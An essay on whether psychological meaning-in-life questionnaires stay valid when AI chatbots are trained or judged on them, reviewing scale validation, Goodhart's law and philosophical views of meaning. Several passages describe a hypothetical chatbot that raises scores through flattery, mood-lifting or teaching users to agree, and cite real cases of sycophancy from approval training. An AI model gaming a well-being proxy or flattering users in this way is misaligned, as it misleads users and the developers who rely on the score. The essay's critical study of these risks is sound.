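# Can psychological measures of meaning in life survive being optimized against?

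## Meaning in life as something to be measured and raised

Meaning in life is a person's feeling that their life makes sense, has purpose and matters. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured it with short questionnaires in which people rate how much they agree with statements about their lives. They built these questionnaires for research, where nobody gains from a high score. Governments now use well-being measures to guide policy, and AI developers have become interested in them because they want to know whether their products do people good. When an organization rewards whatever raises a score, the score may stop tracking what it was meant to measure. How far this problem applies to measures of meaning is an open question.

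### What the term covers

*The Science of Meaning in Life* (King and Hicks, 2021) reviews research on meaning *in* life, which it treats as an experience that people have to varying degrees and can report. It leaves aside the meaning *of* life, the long-standing question in philosophy and theology of whether there is some final answer to what human existence is for. Researchers cannot work out how meaningful a person's life feels from income, job and family alone, so they have to ask. Questionnaires suit this subject well, but researchers have no independent measure to check the answers against.

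Most researchers now divide the experience of meaning in life into three parts, a view that *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* describes as a "tentative consensus". Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, define coherence as the sense that one's life is comprehensible, purpose as a sense of core goals and direction, and significance as a sense that one's life has inherent value and is worth living. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, a retired engineer may understand her life and think it well worth living but have no aim left to pursue. Many researchers use "significance" and "mattering" interchangeably, while others keep "mattering" for a life's importance to the wider universe.

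Meaning in life belongs to a family of measures that includes hedonic and eudaimonic well-being. Hedonic well-being is having many pleasant feelings and few unpleasant ones. Researchers often measure it together with life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of how their life is going. Eudaimonic well-being, from Aristotle's word for flourishing, is living and functioning well, with purpose, growth and good relationships. *Meaning in Life Is Associated with Differing Motivations to Use Social Networking* classes meaning as eudaimonic, though it notes that some scholars see meaning as closely related to well-being rather than a form of it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the aims of AI training, gives examples of how pleasure and longer-term well-being can conflict, such as an athlete who suffers in the gym but takes pride in a personal record, and a smoker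 who enjoys cigarettes but dislikes the habit.

Meaning is harder to separate from mood in the data than in theory. King and Hicks report that people in good moods tend to report more meaning, so a system might raise a meaning score simply by cheering people up.

### From answers to a score

IPPA's *Meaning in Life*, a list of scales from the International Positive Psychology Association, gives "My life matters" as a sample from a questionnaire of eight statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree". Suppose a woman marks 5 on six of the statements and 6 on the other two, and the researcher averages her answers. Her score is 5.25. If she marks 6 on all eight a year later, her score rises by 0.75, whether she has found work she cares about or has only come to read the word "matters" more generously.

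The most widely used instrument, the Meaning in Life Questionnaire, gives separate scores for presence of meaning (how meaningful life feels) and search for meaning (how actively a person looks for it). Anyone trying to raise meaning would most likely focus on increasing presence.

A good scale is reliable, meaning that it gives the same person consistent scores. Researchers often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic based on how closely answers to the different statements go together, where 1 is perfect agreement. Meaning scales do well on this measure. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of attitudes to uploading minds into computers, reports alphas of 0.91 for purpose, 0.92 for comprehension (another name for coherence) and 0.86 for mattering. These figures show that people answer related statements consistently, but they don't establish what the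 statements measure.

A scale also needs construct validity, which is evidence that it measures the quality it is named after and not something else. King and Hicks describe two early scales that fell short, the Purpose in Life test and the Sense of Coherence scale. Both included items about everyday tasks being "a source of pleasure and satisfaction", so a cheerful person could score high on meaning partly because they were cheerful.

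King and Hicks cite more encouraging evidence from a British survey in which more than 7,000 older adults rated how worthwhile they found the things they did in life, from 1 to 10. Higher ratings predicted faster walking speed, better social connections and a lower risk of divorce over the following four years, so they carry some information about people's lives. But nobody was trying to raise the ratings, and the correlation does not show what would happen to walking speeds or marriages if somebody did.

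A score that someone tries to raise in this way is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient, notes that nations that measured GDP came to pursue it at great expense, and that platforms that measured clicks became very good at keeping people hooked. The essay still favours measuring AI's effects on well-being, provided developers remember that the measure is not well-being itself. How soon a measure stops tracking its object depends on how hard someone tries to raise the score and which ways of raising it are easiest.

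### Four uses of a score

The same questionnaire can serve as a research instrument, a public indicator, an evaluation target or a training target, and the pressure on the answers differs greatly between these uses.

Psychologists use research measures of meaning in life to compare people or follow them over time. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put three statements from the Meaning in Life Questionnaire to a sample of more than 5,000 people, no product or budget depended on a high average. Respondents may have overstated how meaningful their lives were, but nobody was adjusting anything to make them do so. According to King and Hicks, nearly 60 percent of the sample chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for "My life has a clear sense of purpose", the statement with the lowest agreement. An optimizer would therefore start with scores that are already high, and much of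 any further gain would come from people who already agree coming to agree more strongly.

When a government publishes average scores, they become a public indicator. Ministers may want credit for a rise, and the figure may influence spending. This pressure is real but diffuse, because a national average moves slowly and for many reasons, and officials have few ways of reaching any one respondent.

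Developers and researchers use an evaluation target to judge or compare systems after building them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, an app whose AI coach, Sunnie, talks with users and leads them into short well-being exercises. The researchers measured psychological outcomes with validated scales. Other evaluations use no human respondents. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues use a language model to rate whether ten AI models' behaviour in simulated conversations supports human flourishing. The measure comes under optimization pressure when developers start to care about the result. A team that builds twenty versions of a coach and releases the one with the highest score has selected for everything that produces high scores, including luck and the quirks of the scale.

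When a score is a training target, developers adjust the system itself to increase it. Anderson and colleagues describe the method now common for chatbots, in which raters compare candidate replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. A developer could replace the raters' preferences with a meaning score. Users would talk with the chatbot and then fill in the scale, and training would strengthen the conversational habits that preceded higher scores. The training procedure would have no information about the users' lives beyond their answers. If flattery raised scores faster than good advice, training would favour flattery, although nobody had chosen it.

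Training a chatbot to raise a measure of meaning puts the most pressure on that measure, partly because the adjustments are automatic and very numerous. Unlike a ministry, a chatbot also talks to each respondent, so it can affect both how a person lives and how they describe their life. Still, the boundary between evaluation and training is blurred in practice, since a benchmark that a developer checks after every round of changes works much like a slow training target.

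### When a measure survives

A measure survives a given amount of optimization if, as its scores rise, other evidence of meaning in life that nobody optimized also improves. The same scale might stay valid for decades as a public indicator but fail within weeks as a training target, so any judgment about whether a measure survives has to specify how much optimization it covers.

The independent evidence may come from what people do, what others observe in them, or a held-out measure. A held-out measure is a separate measure of the same quality that developers never optimize and keep for checking whether gains are real. A second questionnaire with nearly the same wording is a poor check, because someone who has learned to agree that "my life matters" will probably agree that "my life has value" too.

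Suppose a company sells a coaching chatbot. Every month its users rate eight statements such as "My life matters", and the company trains the chatbot to raise the average rating. Over a year the average climbs from 4.8 to 5.9. At the start and end of the year, researchers ask two friends of each user whether the user seems to have a direction in life and keeps up with commitments, and the friends notice no change.

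This could happen in several ways. Training may have favoured conversations that put users in a warm mood shortly before they receive the questionnaire. It may also have favoured conversations that use the questionnaire's vocabulary until users readily agree with its statements. Users who found the coaching hollow may have cancelled, which could raise the average even if no individual changed. Or users' lives may really feel more meaningful in a way their friends cannot see. That possibility deserves some weight because the psychologists define meaning as an inner experience, and friends observe only its outward signs.

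The friends' reports therefore give the company no support for calling the gain real, though they do not prove it false. The scale has not passed the test. Other evidence could still change this conclusion, such as users returning to voluntary work they had dropped. Researchers would also want a comparison group who talk to a version of the chatbot without this training and answer the same questions, since scores can drift for reasons unrelated to the coaching. If the friends' ratings had risen along with the users' scores, and more than in the comparison group, the scale would have survived a year of this training, though it might still fail in the next.

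### Why AI developers have become interested

People bring personal matters to AI systems. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, based on interviews with users of its chatbot Claude, reports that 13.7 percent most wanted personal transformation, with AI as a guide, coach or support. The signals developers can easily collect are poorly suited to such conversations. A user's approval straight after a reply shows that the reply pleased them. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on such approval pushes assistants towards sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement or flattery.

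OpenAI has had this problem with ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that the company had withdrawn an update that made the chatbot too agreeable. It added that OpenAI was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a council of outside experts whose input would help the company "define and measure well-being".

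Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, found that among about 2,000 Claude users, how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company questioned 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Anthropic did not ask about meaning in life, and it wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. The study is observational, so it cannot show whether using Claude changed anyone's well-being. The second survey reached only 28 percent of the original group, so its averages could easily describe the people who stayed rather than the whole group.

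Some researchers want to raise meaning in life as well as measure it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, calls for research that makes human flourishing, including meaning and purpose, a technical target. The paper, whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that companies are adopting AI too fast for lengthy studies of its effects, and so need proxy indicators they can track in real time. Such an indicator would track flourishing less directly than a questionnaire does, adding one more link that could fail under optimization. Anderson and colleagues would first use follow-up surveys for evaluation, and make them training signals only after validation.

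In a direct experiment, researchers would train a chatbot to raise users' scores on a meaning-in-life scale, keep other evidence of meaning out of the training, and check whether that evidence improved along with the scores. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this, so the case has to rest on less direct evidence. Validation studies show what the scores track when nobody is trying to raise them. Philosophical arguments address whether the feeling of meaning is worth raising for its own sake, which no survey can establish. Formal theory gives conditions under which a proxy diverges from what it is meant to measure, but it cannot establish whether a particular questionnaire meets them. Experiments on how people answer questions show which influences can change a score, but not which of them a trained chatbot would learn to exploit. Governments have put happiness metrics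 under real institutional pressure, though it has been slow and diffuse. Social media platforms and chatbots have been under much stronger pressure, but to increase clicks and approval rather than users' ratings of meaning in their lives.

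## What the questionnaires ask and how well they have been validated

Psychologists have written many questionnaires about meaning, purpose and flourishing. Some measure only meaning, while others include it in a broader well-being score. The table lists seven that researchers often use.

| Questionnaire | Length and parts | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in Life Test | 20 items, one score | "If I could choose, I would...", with answers from "prefer never to have been born" to "live nine more lives just like this one" |
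| Life Regard Index | 28 items: 14 on having a framework for one's life, 14 on fulfilling it | "I feel really good about my life" |
| Ryff's scales of psychological well-being | Six parts (autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, positive relations, purpose in life, self-acceptance); 18 items in the short version | "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them" |
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ) | 10 items: five on presence of meaning, five on search for it | "My life has a clear sense of purpose" |
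| Schnell's Sources of Meaning and Meaning in Life Questionnaire (SoMe) | 151 items, most of them on possible sources of meaning; a short meaningfulness scale covers coherence, significance, direction and belonging | "I lead a fulfilled life" |
| PERMA-Profiler | 15 core items, three each on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | "To what extent do you lead a purposeful and meaningful life?" |
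| VanderWeele's flourishing measure | 10 core items in five areas, two of them on meaning and purpose | "I understand my purpose in life" |

A broad score can rise while the answers to its meaning items stay the same. The flourishing measure by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele averages ten answers. Only two concern meaning: the item in the table and a question about how worthwhile people find what they do, which also appears in national surveys. If a company's users gained a point on each of the other eight items and nothing on these two, the company could report a gain of 0.8 in flourishing. *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, a review chapter, leaves the measure out because researchers have gathered less evidence on it than on the older hedonic and eudaimonic scales.

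### Mood and suicide in the older scales

Besides the items on pleasure that King and Hicks criticize, the Purpose in Life Test has one on how seriously respondents have considered suicide. The Life Regard Index has one on whether respondents feel really good about their lives. Steger, Frazier and colleagues objected in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* that these items could reflect mood too.

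If a questionnaire counts suicidal thoughts as a sign of low meaning, depressed people will score low on it almost by definition. A psychologist who uses it to test whether people who lack meaning are more likely to become depressed will then find a link whether or not one exists. Earlier studies had found that scores on the Purpose in Life Test correlated at 0.78 with pleasant feelings and −0.78 with unpleasant ones. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so the test shared about 61 percent of its variation with mood.

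People score higher on both older scales after psychotherapy, but because of the same fault, the scores cannot show whether these people have found more meaning or only become less depressed.

### Building a cleaner scale

Steger and colleagues published the MLQ in 2006 to separate meaning from these other qualities. They wrote 83 statements, avoiding any mention of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and kept the 44 that best met their standards of clarity and content. In the first study, 151 psychology students answered all 44. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in related ways. Two large groups stood out, one about having meaning and one about looking for it. The team kept 17 statements that belonged strongly to one group and hardly at all to the other, tried them on another 154 students, and cut them to ten.

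A second study, with 400 students, produced the same two groups. Across the three studies, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.82 and 0.86 for presence and 0.86 or 0.87 for search, which is good for five-item scales. Presence correlated at 0.46 with life satisfaction and at −0.48 with depression. It barely correlated (−0.08) with a test of how much people want others' approval, which suggests that respondents were not simply trying to look good.

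The five statements behind the presence score cover only understanding and purpose. Two concern understanding, such as "I understand my life's meaning", and three concern purpose, including "My life has no clear purpose", which is reverse-scored. None is about whether one's life matters, although Martela and Steger later counted this, which they called significance, as one of the three parts of meaning. A chatbot that helped a lonely user feel that they mattered to other people would not raise the user's score unless their answers about purpose or understanding also improved.

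The MLQ's copyright notice allows free use in research and clinical work but prohibits commercial use, so a company could not simply build the questionnaire into a product.

### How far friends agree

In the third study, Steger and colleagues asked students to fill in the MLQ, the two older meaning scales and several well-being scales twice, one month apart. Each student also asked three or four friends or relatives to fill in the same scales about the student. Of the 149 students who started, 70 completed both rounds and returned at least three of these reports.

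Students' presence scores correlated at 0.70 with their scores a month earlier, and their search scores correlated at 0.73, so students kept roughly the same position relative to one another.

The new scale also separated meaning from general well-being better than the older ones did. On average, presence scores correlated at 0.44 with the students' scores for life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism, compared with 0.70 for the Purpose in Life Test and 0.68 for the Life Regard Index. The lower correlation is the best evidence that removing the mood items worked.

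Agreement with the friends was weaker. Students' presence scores correlated at 0.28 with their friends' reports in the first round and 0.39 in the second, so the two shared only 8 to 15 percent of their variation. The average correlation was higher on the older scales, at 0.43 for the Purpose in Life Test and 0.50 for the Life Regard Index. This may be because friends can see whether someone is cheerful more easily than whether they find life meaningful.

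In the first round, students' presence scores correlated more strongly with their own life satisfaction scores (0.41) than with their friends' reports of presence (0.28). Some people probably rate everything about their lives favourably. A training process that encouraged this habit would raise scores for presence, life satisfaction and optimism together, which could be mistaken for confirmation that users were better off.

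Steger and colleagues told the friends to answer as they thought the student would, so the friends were predicting questionnaire responses rather than giving their own opinion of how meaningful the student's life was. If a coaching chatbot taught a user to talk constantly about purpose, a friend given these instructions would predict a high score. Researchers who wanted to use friends' reports as a held-out measure would need to ask for the friends' own opinion, and to expect modest agreement with self-reports even if optimization had not distorted the scores.

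### Scores near the top of the scale

Most people who answer the presence items already score high. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Schutte, Wissing and colleagues, 2016) examined the answers of 601 adults in South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Three quarters of all answers to the presence items were on the favourable side of the midpoint, and about a fifth were the most favourable option.

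A Rasch analysis places people and statements on a single line. A person's position, θ, stands for how much meaning they have, and a statement's position, δ, for how hard it is to agree with. Each step up the seven possible answers has a threshold, τ. If P(k) is the probability that the person chooses answer k, then:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − τ(k)

For "My life has a clear sense of purpose", Schutte and colleagues estimated δ at 0.17 and the threshold between the top two answers, "mostly true" and "absolutely true", at 2.82. A person at 2.99 on the line (0.17 + 2.82) is therefore equally likely to choose either. At 4, a person chooses the top answer almost three times as often as the one below it, and at 5 more than seven times as often. Someone who moved from 4 to 5 would have gained a good deal of meaning, according to the model, but would give nearly the same answers, so a system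 trained on the scale would get almost no reward for helping them.

Schutte and colleagues concluded that the presence scale gave little information about people with high levels of meaning, who were the majority of their sample, and would probably miss any gains these people made. Most people may find life about as meaningful as it can be, but the researchers ask whether Nelson Mandela really experienced no more meaning than the average respondent, or whether the scale fails to capture the difference. They also suspect that the five statements are close paraphrases, so that the scale works much like a measure with one or two items. If so, this repetition accounts for part of its high alpha.

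Answers to the negatively worded statement, "My life has no clear purpose", fitted poorly with answers to the others, and Schutte and colleagues recommended dropping it. Travezaño-Cabrera, Vilca and colleagues (2022), in *Meaning of life questionnaire (MLQ) in peruvian undergraduate students*, also found that the scale worked better without it. But without it, every presence statement is positively worded, so a person who agrees with everything gets the highest possible presence score. This matters little in a survey of students, but more when a chatbot may be teaching its users to agree.

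### Comparing countries

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when the same score means the same thing across groups or occasions. This holds better between some groups than others. Schutte and colleagues found no sign that men and women, or people of different ages and levels of education, used the presence items differently. Travezaño-Cabrera and colleagues found the same for men and women among 581 Peruvian students.

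At the same overall level of meaning, Australians were less willing than South Africans to agree that they understood their life's meaning, but more willing to agree that they had a good sense of what made their lives meaningful. A gap between two countries' average scores could therefore come partly from how people in each country read the statements.

The search score varies even more. Travezaño-Cabrera and colleagues list studies from Japan, China, Iran and Nigeria in which people who reported more meaning also searched for it more. People who reported more meaning searched less in the United States, Italy, India and several other countries. Searching may be a sign that something is missing in some countries and part of a good life in others, so a developer could not treat a fall in search scores as progress everywhere.

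### Stability over a year

Presence scores become less stable as the interval between tests grows. Steger and Kashdan (2007), in *Stability and Specificity of Meaning in Life and Life Satisfaction*, cite a correlation of 0.80 over two weeks. They also sent the MLQ again to students who had filled it in about 13 months earlier, and the two sets of presence scores correlated at 0.41 among the 82 students they analysed. The correlation was 0.50 for search and 0.40 for life satisfaction. Only 29 percent of the students they contacted replied, and the researchers had switched from paper to email, which may have lowered the correlations.

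Results from other samples vary. *Stability and changes in meaning in life profiles* reports a correlation of 0.42 for presence between two surveys of 302 Chinese university students. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the meaning in life questionnaire*, surveyed 328 Chinese students four times in a year and found correlations between 0.64 and 0.76. Presence scores are stable enough to describe a person, though they can still change. A correlation cannot show whether people's lives changed or only their answers.

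Luo and colleagues also tested whether the MLQ's statements kept their meaning over the year. They checked in turn that the statements still formed the same two groups, that each statement was as closely tied to its group as before, that people with the same underlying level gave the same average answer to each statement, and that the amount of random error had not changed. The MLQ passed all four checks. On the last and strictest, the main fit index dropped by 0.010, which is right at the usual limit, though a second index barely changed.

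This result covers a year in which nobody set out to change how the students understood the questions. The method could detect some of the changes that a trained chatbot might cause. If users came to read the word "purpose" more generously, their answers to the purpose statements would rise more than their other answers, and a researcher would notice. But because the method works by comparing the statements with one another, it would miss a change that led users to rate every statement about meaning more generously. All five answers would rise together, and a researcher would interpret the rise as a real gain in meaning.

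### Global and daily reports

All seven questionnaires ask people to sum up their lives as a whole, in what are called global reports. Daily reports cover a single moment or day. In *Have a good day!*, a study of meaningful and pleasant activities, 62 students filled in Schnell's meaningfulness scale and then carried a small device for a week. It beeped at random five times a day, and each time they recorded what they were doing and rated the experience.

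A person's global rating of meaning can differ from the average of their daily ratings. A nurse might say that her life is very meaningful but give middling ratings to most hours of an ordinary shift, which include paperwork and waiting for lifts. Neither answer would be wrong. When she sums up her life, she gives more weight to her beliefs about nursing and a few memorable patients than to the paperwork.

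Global answers may therefore be easier to raise. A chatbot could help the nurse tell a better story about her work without changing anything in her week. Some psychologists would count that as a gain, since making sense of one's life is part of meaning. Daily reports would still be a useful held-out measure, because they would show whether the new story had changed how she experienced her ordinary hours. But they are expensive to collect, and they are still self-reports.

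### Do scales of meaning and happiness measure different things?

Eudaimonic scales, including those for meaning, are supposed to measure something that hedonic scales miss, but psychologists disagree about whether they do, partly because there is no agreement on what eudaimonic well-being consists of. Martela and Sheldon (2019) counted at least 45 ways researchers had measured it, using 63 constructs, often with little overlap.

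*Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence against a separate kind of well-being. The team gave 517 American adults the PERMA-Profiler along with measures of life satisfaction, happiness and negative emotion. After removing random error, they estimated a correlation of 0.98 between what the PERMA parts had in common and what the other measures had in common. The correlation was still 0.95 when they left out happiness and positive emotion so that the two sides no longer shared any content. Todd Kashdan, who co-wrote the paper, has long criticized dividing happiness into two types.

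The researchers also checked the result in other ways. Both kinds of well-being had nearly the same correlations with 24 character strengths, such as gratitude and curiosity. When the researchers sorted people by their pattern of scores, they found groups that were low, medium or high on everything, but no group that was high on meaning and low on happiness. Larger studies have found similar results. One study of more than 41,000 people, cited by Goodman and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.97 between positive feelings and positive functioning.

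These figures describe what the parts share, but the parts themselves are less alike. Meaning correlated at 0.69 with life satisfaction and 0.78 with positive emotion, and Goodman and colleagues state that their results do not imply that meaning and positive emotion are identical. Defenders of PERMA reply that Martin Seligman, who proposed it, meant the five parts as building blocks of well-being, not as a new kind of well-being, in which case one would expect a single common factor.

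The correlation between factors also depends on the statistical method. The standard method lets each part of a questionnaire count towards only one factor, which can raise the correlation. When Goodman and colleagues relaxed this rule, the correlation fell to 0.85, and meaning grouped with engagement and accomplishment, separately from happiness and satisfaction. Other researchers who used the looser method found correlations of 0.36 to 0.60 among subjective, psychological and social well-being. Goodman and colleagues object that these researchers relied on one technique and ignored the others.

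*Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) supports a middle position. It compared pleasant feeling, life satisfaction, fulfilment of desires, eudaimonia, and a deliberately lowbrow scale of wealth, beauty, sex and status. After correction for unreliability, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. Eudaimonia correlated at 0.62 with pleasant feeling, which is high but low enough that a person can easily have one without the other. The two also had different correlates, such as open-mindedness, which correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only 0.12 with pleasant feeling.

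The eudaimonia scale by Margolis and colleagues has items on attainments such as realizing one's creative or intellectual potential. Ryff's scales, which many researchers use for eudaimonia, were harder to tell apart from satisfaction, correlating with it at 0.85. Margolis and colleagues attribute this to the content of the items. For instance, "The demands of everyday life often get me down" seems to measure negative emotion. The Purpose in Life Test has a more serious form of the same fault.

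Ryff's six parts have also been criticised for overlapping. The sociologists Kristen Springer and Robert Hauser analysed several large American surveys and found the overlap so heavy that respondents seemed hardly to distinguish the parts. Carol Ryff and Burton Singer replied that a model with six parts still fitted the data better than simpler ones, and that the parts relate differently to factors such as age and health. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* gives Ryff some support. In that analysis, her parts mostly grouped together, separately from measures of feeling and satisfaction. Purpose, personal growth and autonomy were furthest from those measures, while self-acceptance, mastery and good relationships were closer to them.

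Meaning and happiness seem to be distinct qualities that usually rise and fall together. Much of this correlation may arise because, in ordinary life, things like a good marriage or satisfying work raise both. A system trained to raise one could still do so without raising the other. A happiness scale would also be of little use as a held-out measure of meaning, because anything that led people to rate their lives more favourably would probably raise scores on both.

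Margolis and colleagues found that every kind of well-being they measured correlated with socially desirable responding, the habit of describing oneself in flattering terms. The correlations ranged from 0.25 for the lowbrow scale to 0.49 for pleasant feeling. The figure for the MLQ was near zero, but it came from another team using a different test of socially desirable responding. Margolis and colleagues' test includes statements such as "I am very confident of my judgments", which people whose lives are going well might honestly agree with.

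### Health and mortality

Purpose scores predict how long people live. *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* followed 12,998 older American adults for four years. The quarter with the highest scores had a 46 percent lower risk of dying than the quarter with the lowest, and the risks for the two quarters in between were 19 and 26 percent lower. High scorers also had a 23 percent lower risk of stroke and a 28 percent lower risk of physical limitations. Scores had little or no link with diabetes, cancer or heart disease.

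Pooled results are more modest. *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate*, a review article, reports that people with a stronger sense of purpose had a 17 percent lower risk of death across several studies. Many of the underlying measures were crude. *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults* notes that six of the nine studies in an earlier meta-analysis relied on a single question, such as whether people had *ikigai*, a Japanese word for something to live for.

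The evidence is weaker for meaning itself than for purpose. The review article describes a five-year study of 1,361 older Americans in which meaning in life had no clear relationship with mortality. The study adjusted for how healthy people said they were, which may have hidden part of a real effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat purpose and meaning as interchangeable. Someone who trained a system on the MLQ and cited the mortality figures for purpose would be relying on evidence for a different measure.

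None of these studies shows that purpose keeps people alive. Illness can force people to give up their plans, so some people with low scores may already have been dying. The study of 12,998 adults controlled for the purpose people had reported before it began, which helps with this problem but cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups.

Even if purpose does protect health, it must do so through some mechanism, such as the things it leads people to do. A retired teacher who runs a reading group has a reason to get up, walk to the library and keep her medical appointments. If a chatbot persuaded her neighbour to agree more strongly that his life had a clear purpose, but he still stayed at home, his score might match hers without any of the health benefit.

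### Scores that nobody was trying to raise

All this evidence comes from settings where nobody was trying to raise the score. Respondents were mostly students, online workers and participants in long-running health surveys. Their scores differed mainly because their lives, temperaments, moods and habits of answering differed. The correlations with life satisfaction, friends' reports and mortality depend on this mixture of causes.

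Under optimization, people's answers would also depend on how the system had learned to influence them. If it learned to help users find work and friendships they cared about, the old correlations might hold. But if it learned to change how they answered, the scale could keep its two factors, its high alpha and its close relationship with life satisfaction while losing its connection to health and to what friends observe. Most validation studies of the MLQ check the properties that would survive and have no data on health or friends' observations, so a developer could rerun a standard validation on a thoroughly gamed scale and get a good result.

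## Whether feeling that life is meaningful is enough

A questionnaire can be the wrong target even if it measures exactly what psychologists designed it to measure. Psychologists define meaning in life as a feeling. Many philosophers use the same words for a quality of the life itself, which might not match what the person feels. If only the feeling counts, then any method of raising it succeeds, and a score fails only when it stops tracking the feeling. But if a meaningful life takes more than the feeling, even a perfectly accurate score could rise while people's lives became no more meaningful.

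### Sisyphus fills in a questionnaire

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1967) treats this as a perfect image of a meaningless existence. For Taylor, it is meaningless because nothing comes of the labour, however hard it is, so rolling a pebble would be just as meaningless. Taylor then imagines that the gods, out of perverse mercy, put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones more than anything else. The stone still rolls back, but Sisyphus now feels as if he has entered heaven.

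Sisyphus would get the highest possible score for presence of meaning. He would mark "absolutely true" for "My life has a clear sense of purpose", and on the Purpose in Life Test he would choose to "live nine more lives just like this one". If researchers asked him halfway up the hill what he was feeling, he would say he was absorbed in his work. If they asked his friends whether he had a direction in life and kept his commitments, the friends would say yes. These checks might expose a chatbot that had merely taught its users to agree with a questionnaire, but they would reveal nothing wrong with Sisyphus's results, because he really does feel this way and someone would have to ask what the stone rolling is for to fault them.

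At first, Taylor says that Sisyphus's existence is as meaningless as before, since only his view of it has changed. But Taylor finds the alternatives no better. If the stones became part of a beautiful temple at the top, the work would have a point, but once Sisyphus had finished, he could only admire the temple for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Taylor adds that real achievements do not last. He describes a ruined farmhouse whose builders would be sad to see it now, but who never needed to ask what it was all for while they were building it. They cared about the work and had the will to do it. He concludes that meaning comes "from within us", and that the strange contentment the gods gave Sisyphus is about the best that anyone can hope for.

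This is a good argument against the idea that only permanent results make life meaningful, but it is weaker against more modest standards. Unlike rolling the stone, a nurse's work to ease a patient's last week is worthwhile even if nobody remembers it a century later.

### Wolf's two conditions

Susan Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person has to love something worthy of love and be able to do something about it, such as create, protect or promote it. This standard does not require permanence. Many things qualify, including friendship, political causes, playing the cello and making pastry, but smoking cannabis all day and copying out *War and Peace* by hand do not. Wolf also thinks that devotion to a thing should be in some proportion to its value. A goldfish's comfort may matter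 a little, but not enough for a woman to build her life around it.

Wolf suspects that the substance the gods mercifully gave Sisyphus left him worse off in at least one respect. She argues that finding something fulfilling means seeing it as good apart from one's own enjoyment, which is why people would not naturally call a pleasant day on the beach fulfilling. So the substance must have either deluded Sisyphus about the value of rolling stones or dulled his mind until he could not see the futility. She adds that people want their lives to be worthwhile, and cannot satisfy this wish by feeling that they are, any more than they can stop being alone by feeling that they have company. Much of her case depends on this comparison, which would not persuade someone who wanted only to feel less lonely.

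Wolf does not think that doing something valuable is enough either. She imagines that Sisyphus's stone rolling, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. If he does not care about the community, she thinks this adds no meaning to his life.

A questionnaire can detect whether people are attracted to what they do, but not whether it deserves their devotion. One of Wolf's examples is a young lawyer who sees his defence of an unscrupulous company as a noble act of justice, and he would probably score high. Tolstoy would probably have scored low during the period when he could see no value in his own writing.

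Philosophers call views like Taylor's subjectivist because they make meaning depend on a person's own attitudes. Objectivists hold that meaning depends at least partly on something else. Wolf's view is a hybrid, and other objectivists give feelings a smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), Thaddeus Metz traces meaning to exceptional uses of people's rational nature. He thinks being attracted to what one does can make life more meaningful but is not necessary. On his view, a charity worker like Mother Teresa who found her work boring could still have a somewhat meaningful life, whereas on Wolf's the work would add no meaning.

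In *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, Stevenson holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that it makes others better off, minus any harm it does them, regardless of how the person living it feels. If Sisyphus scared off vultures that threatened other people, this would give his life meaning whether or not he knew about it. Stevenson argues that subjectivists confuse finding life meaningful with its being meaningful, and that their theories are really about fulfilment. If Stevenson is right, meaning questionnaires are misnamed, though fulfilment may still be worth measuring.

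### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feelings are not everything is Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. They choose their experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Someone who chose well would report a life full of purpose. Nozick expects people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks someone who has spent years in the tank has no character at all, brave, kind or otherwise.

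A later version includes a more ordinary case. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never finds out that the critics snicker at his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Nozick says few parents would want such a life for their child, however good it felt.

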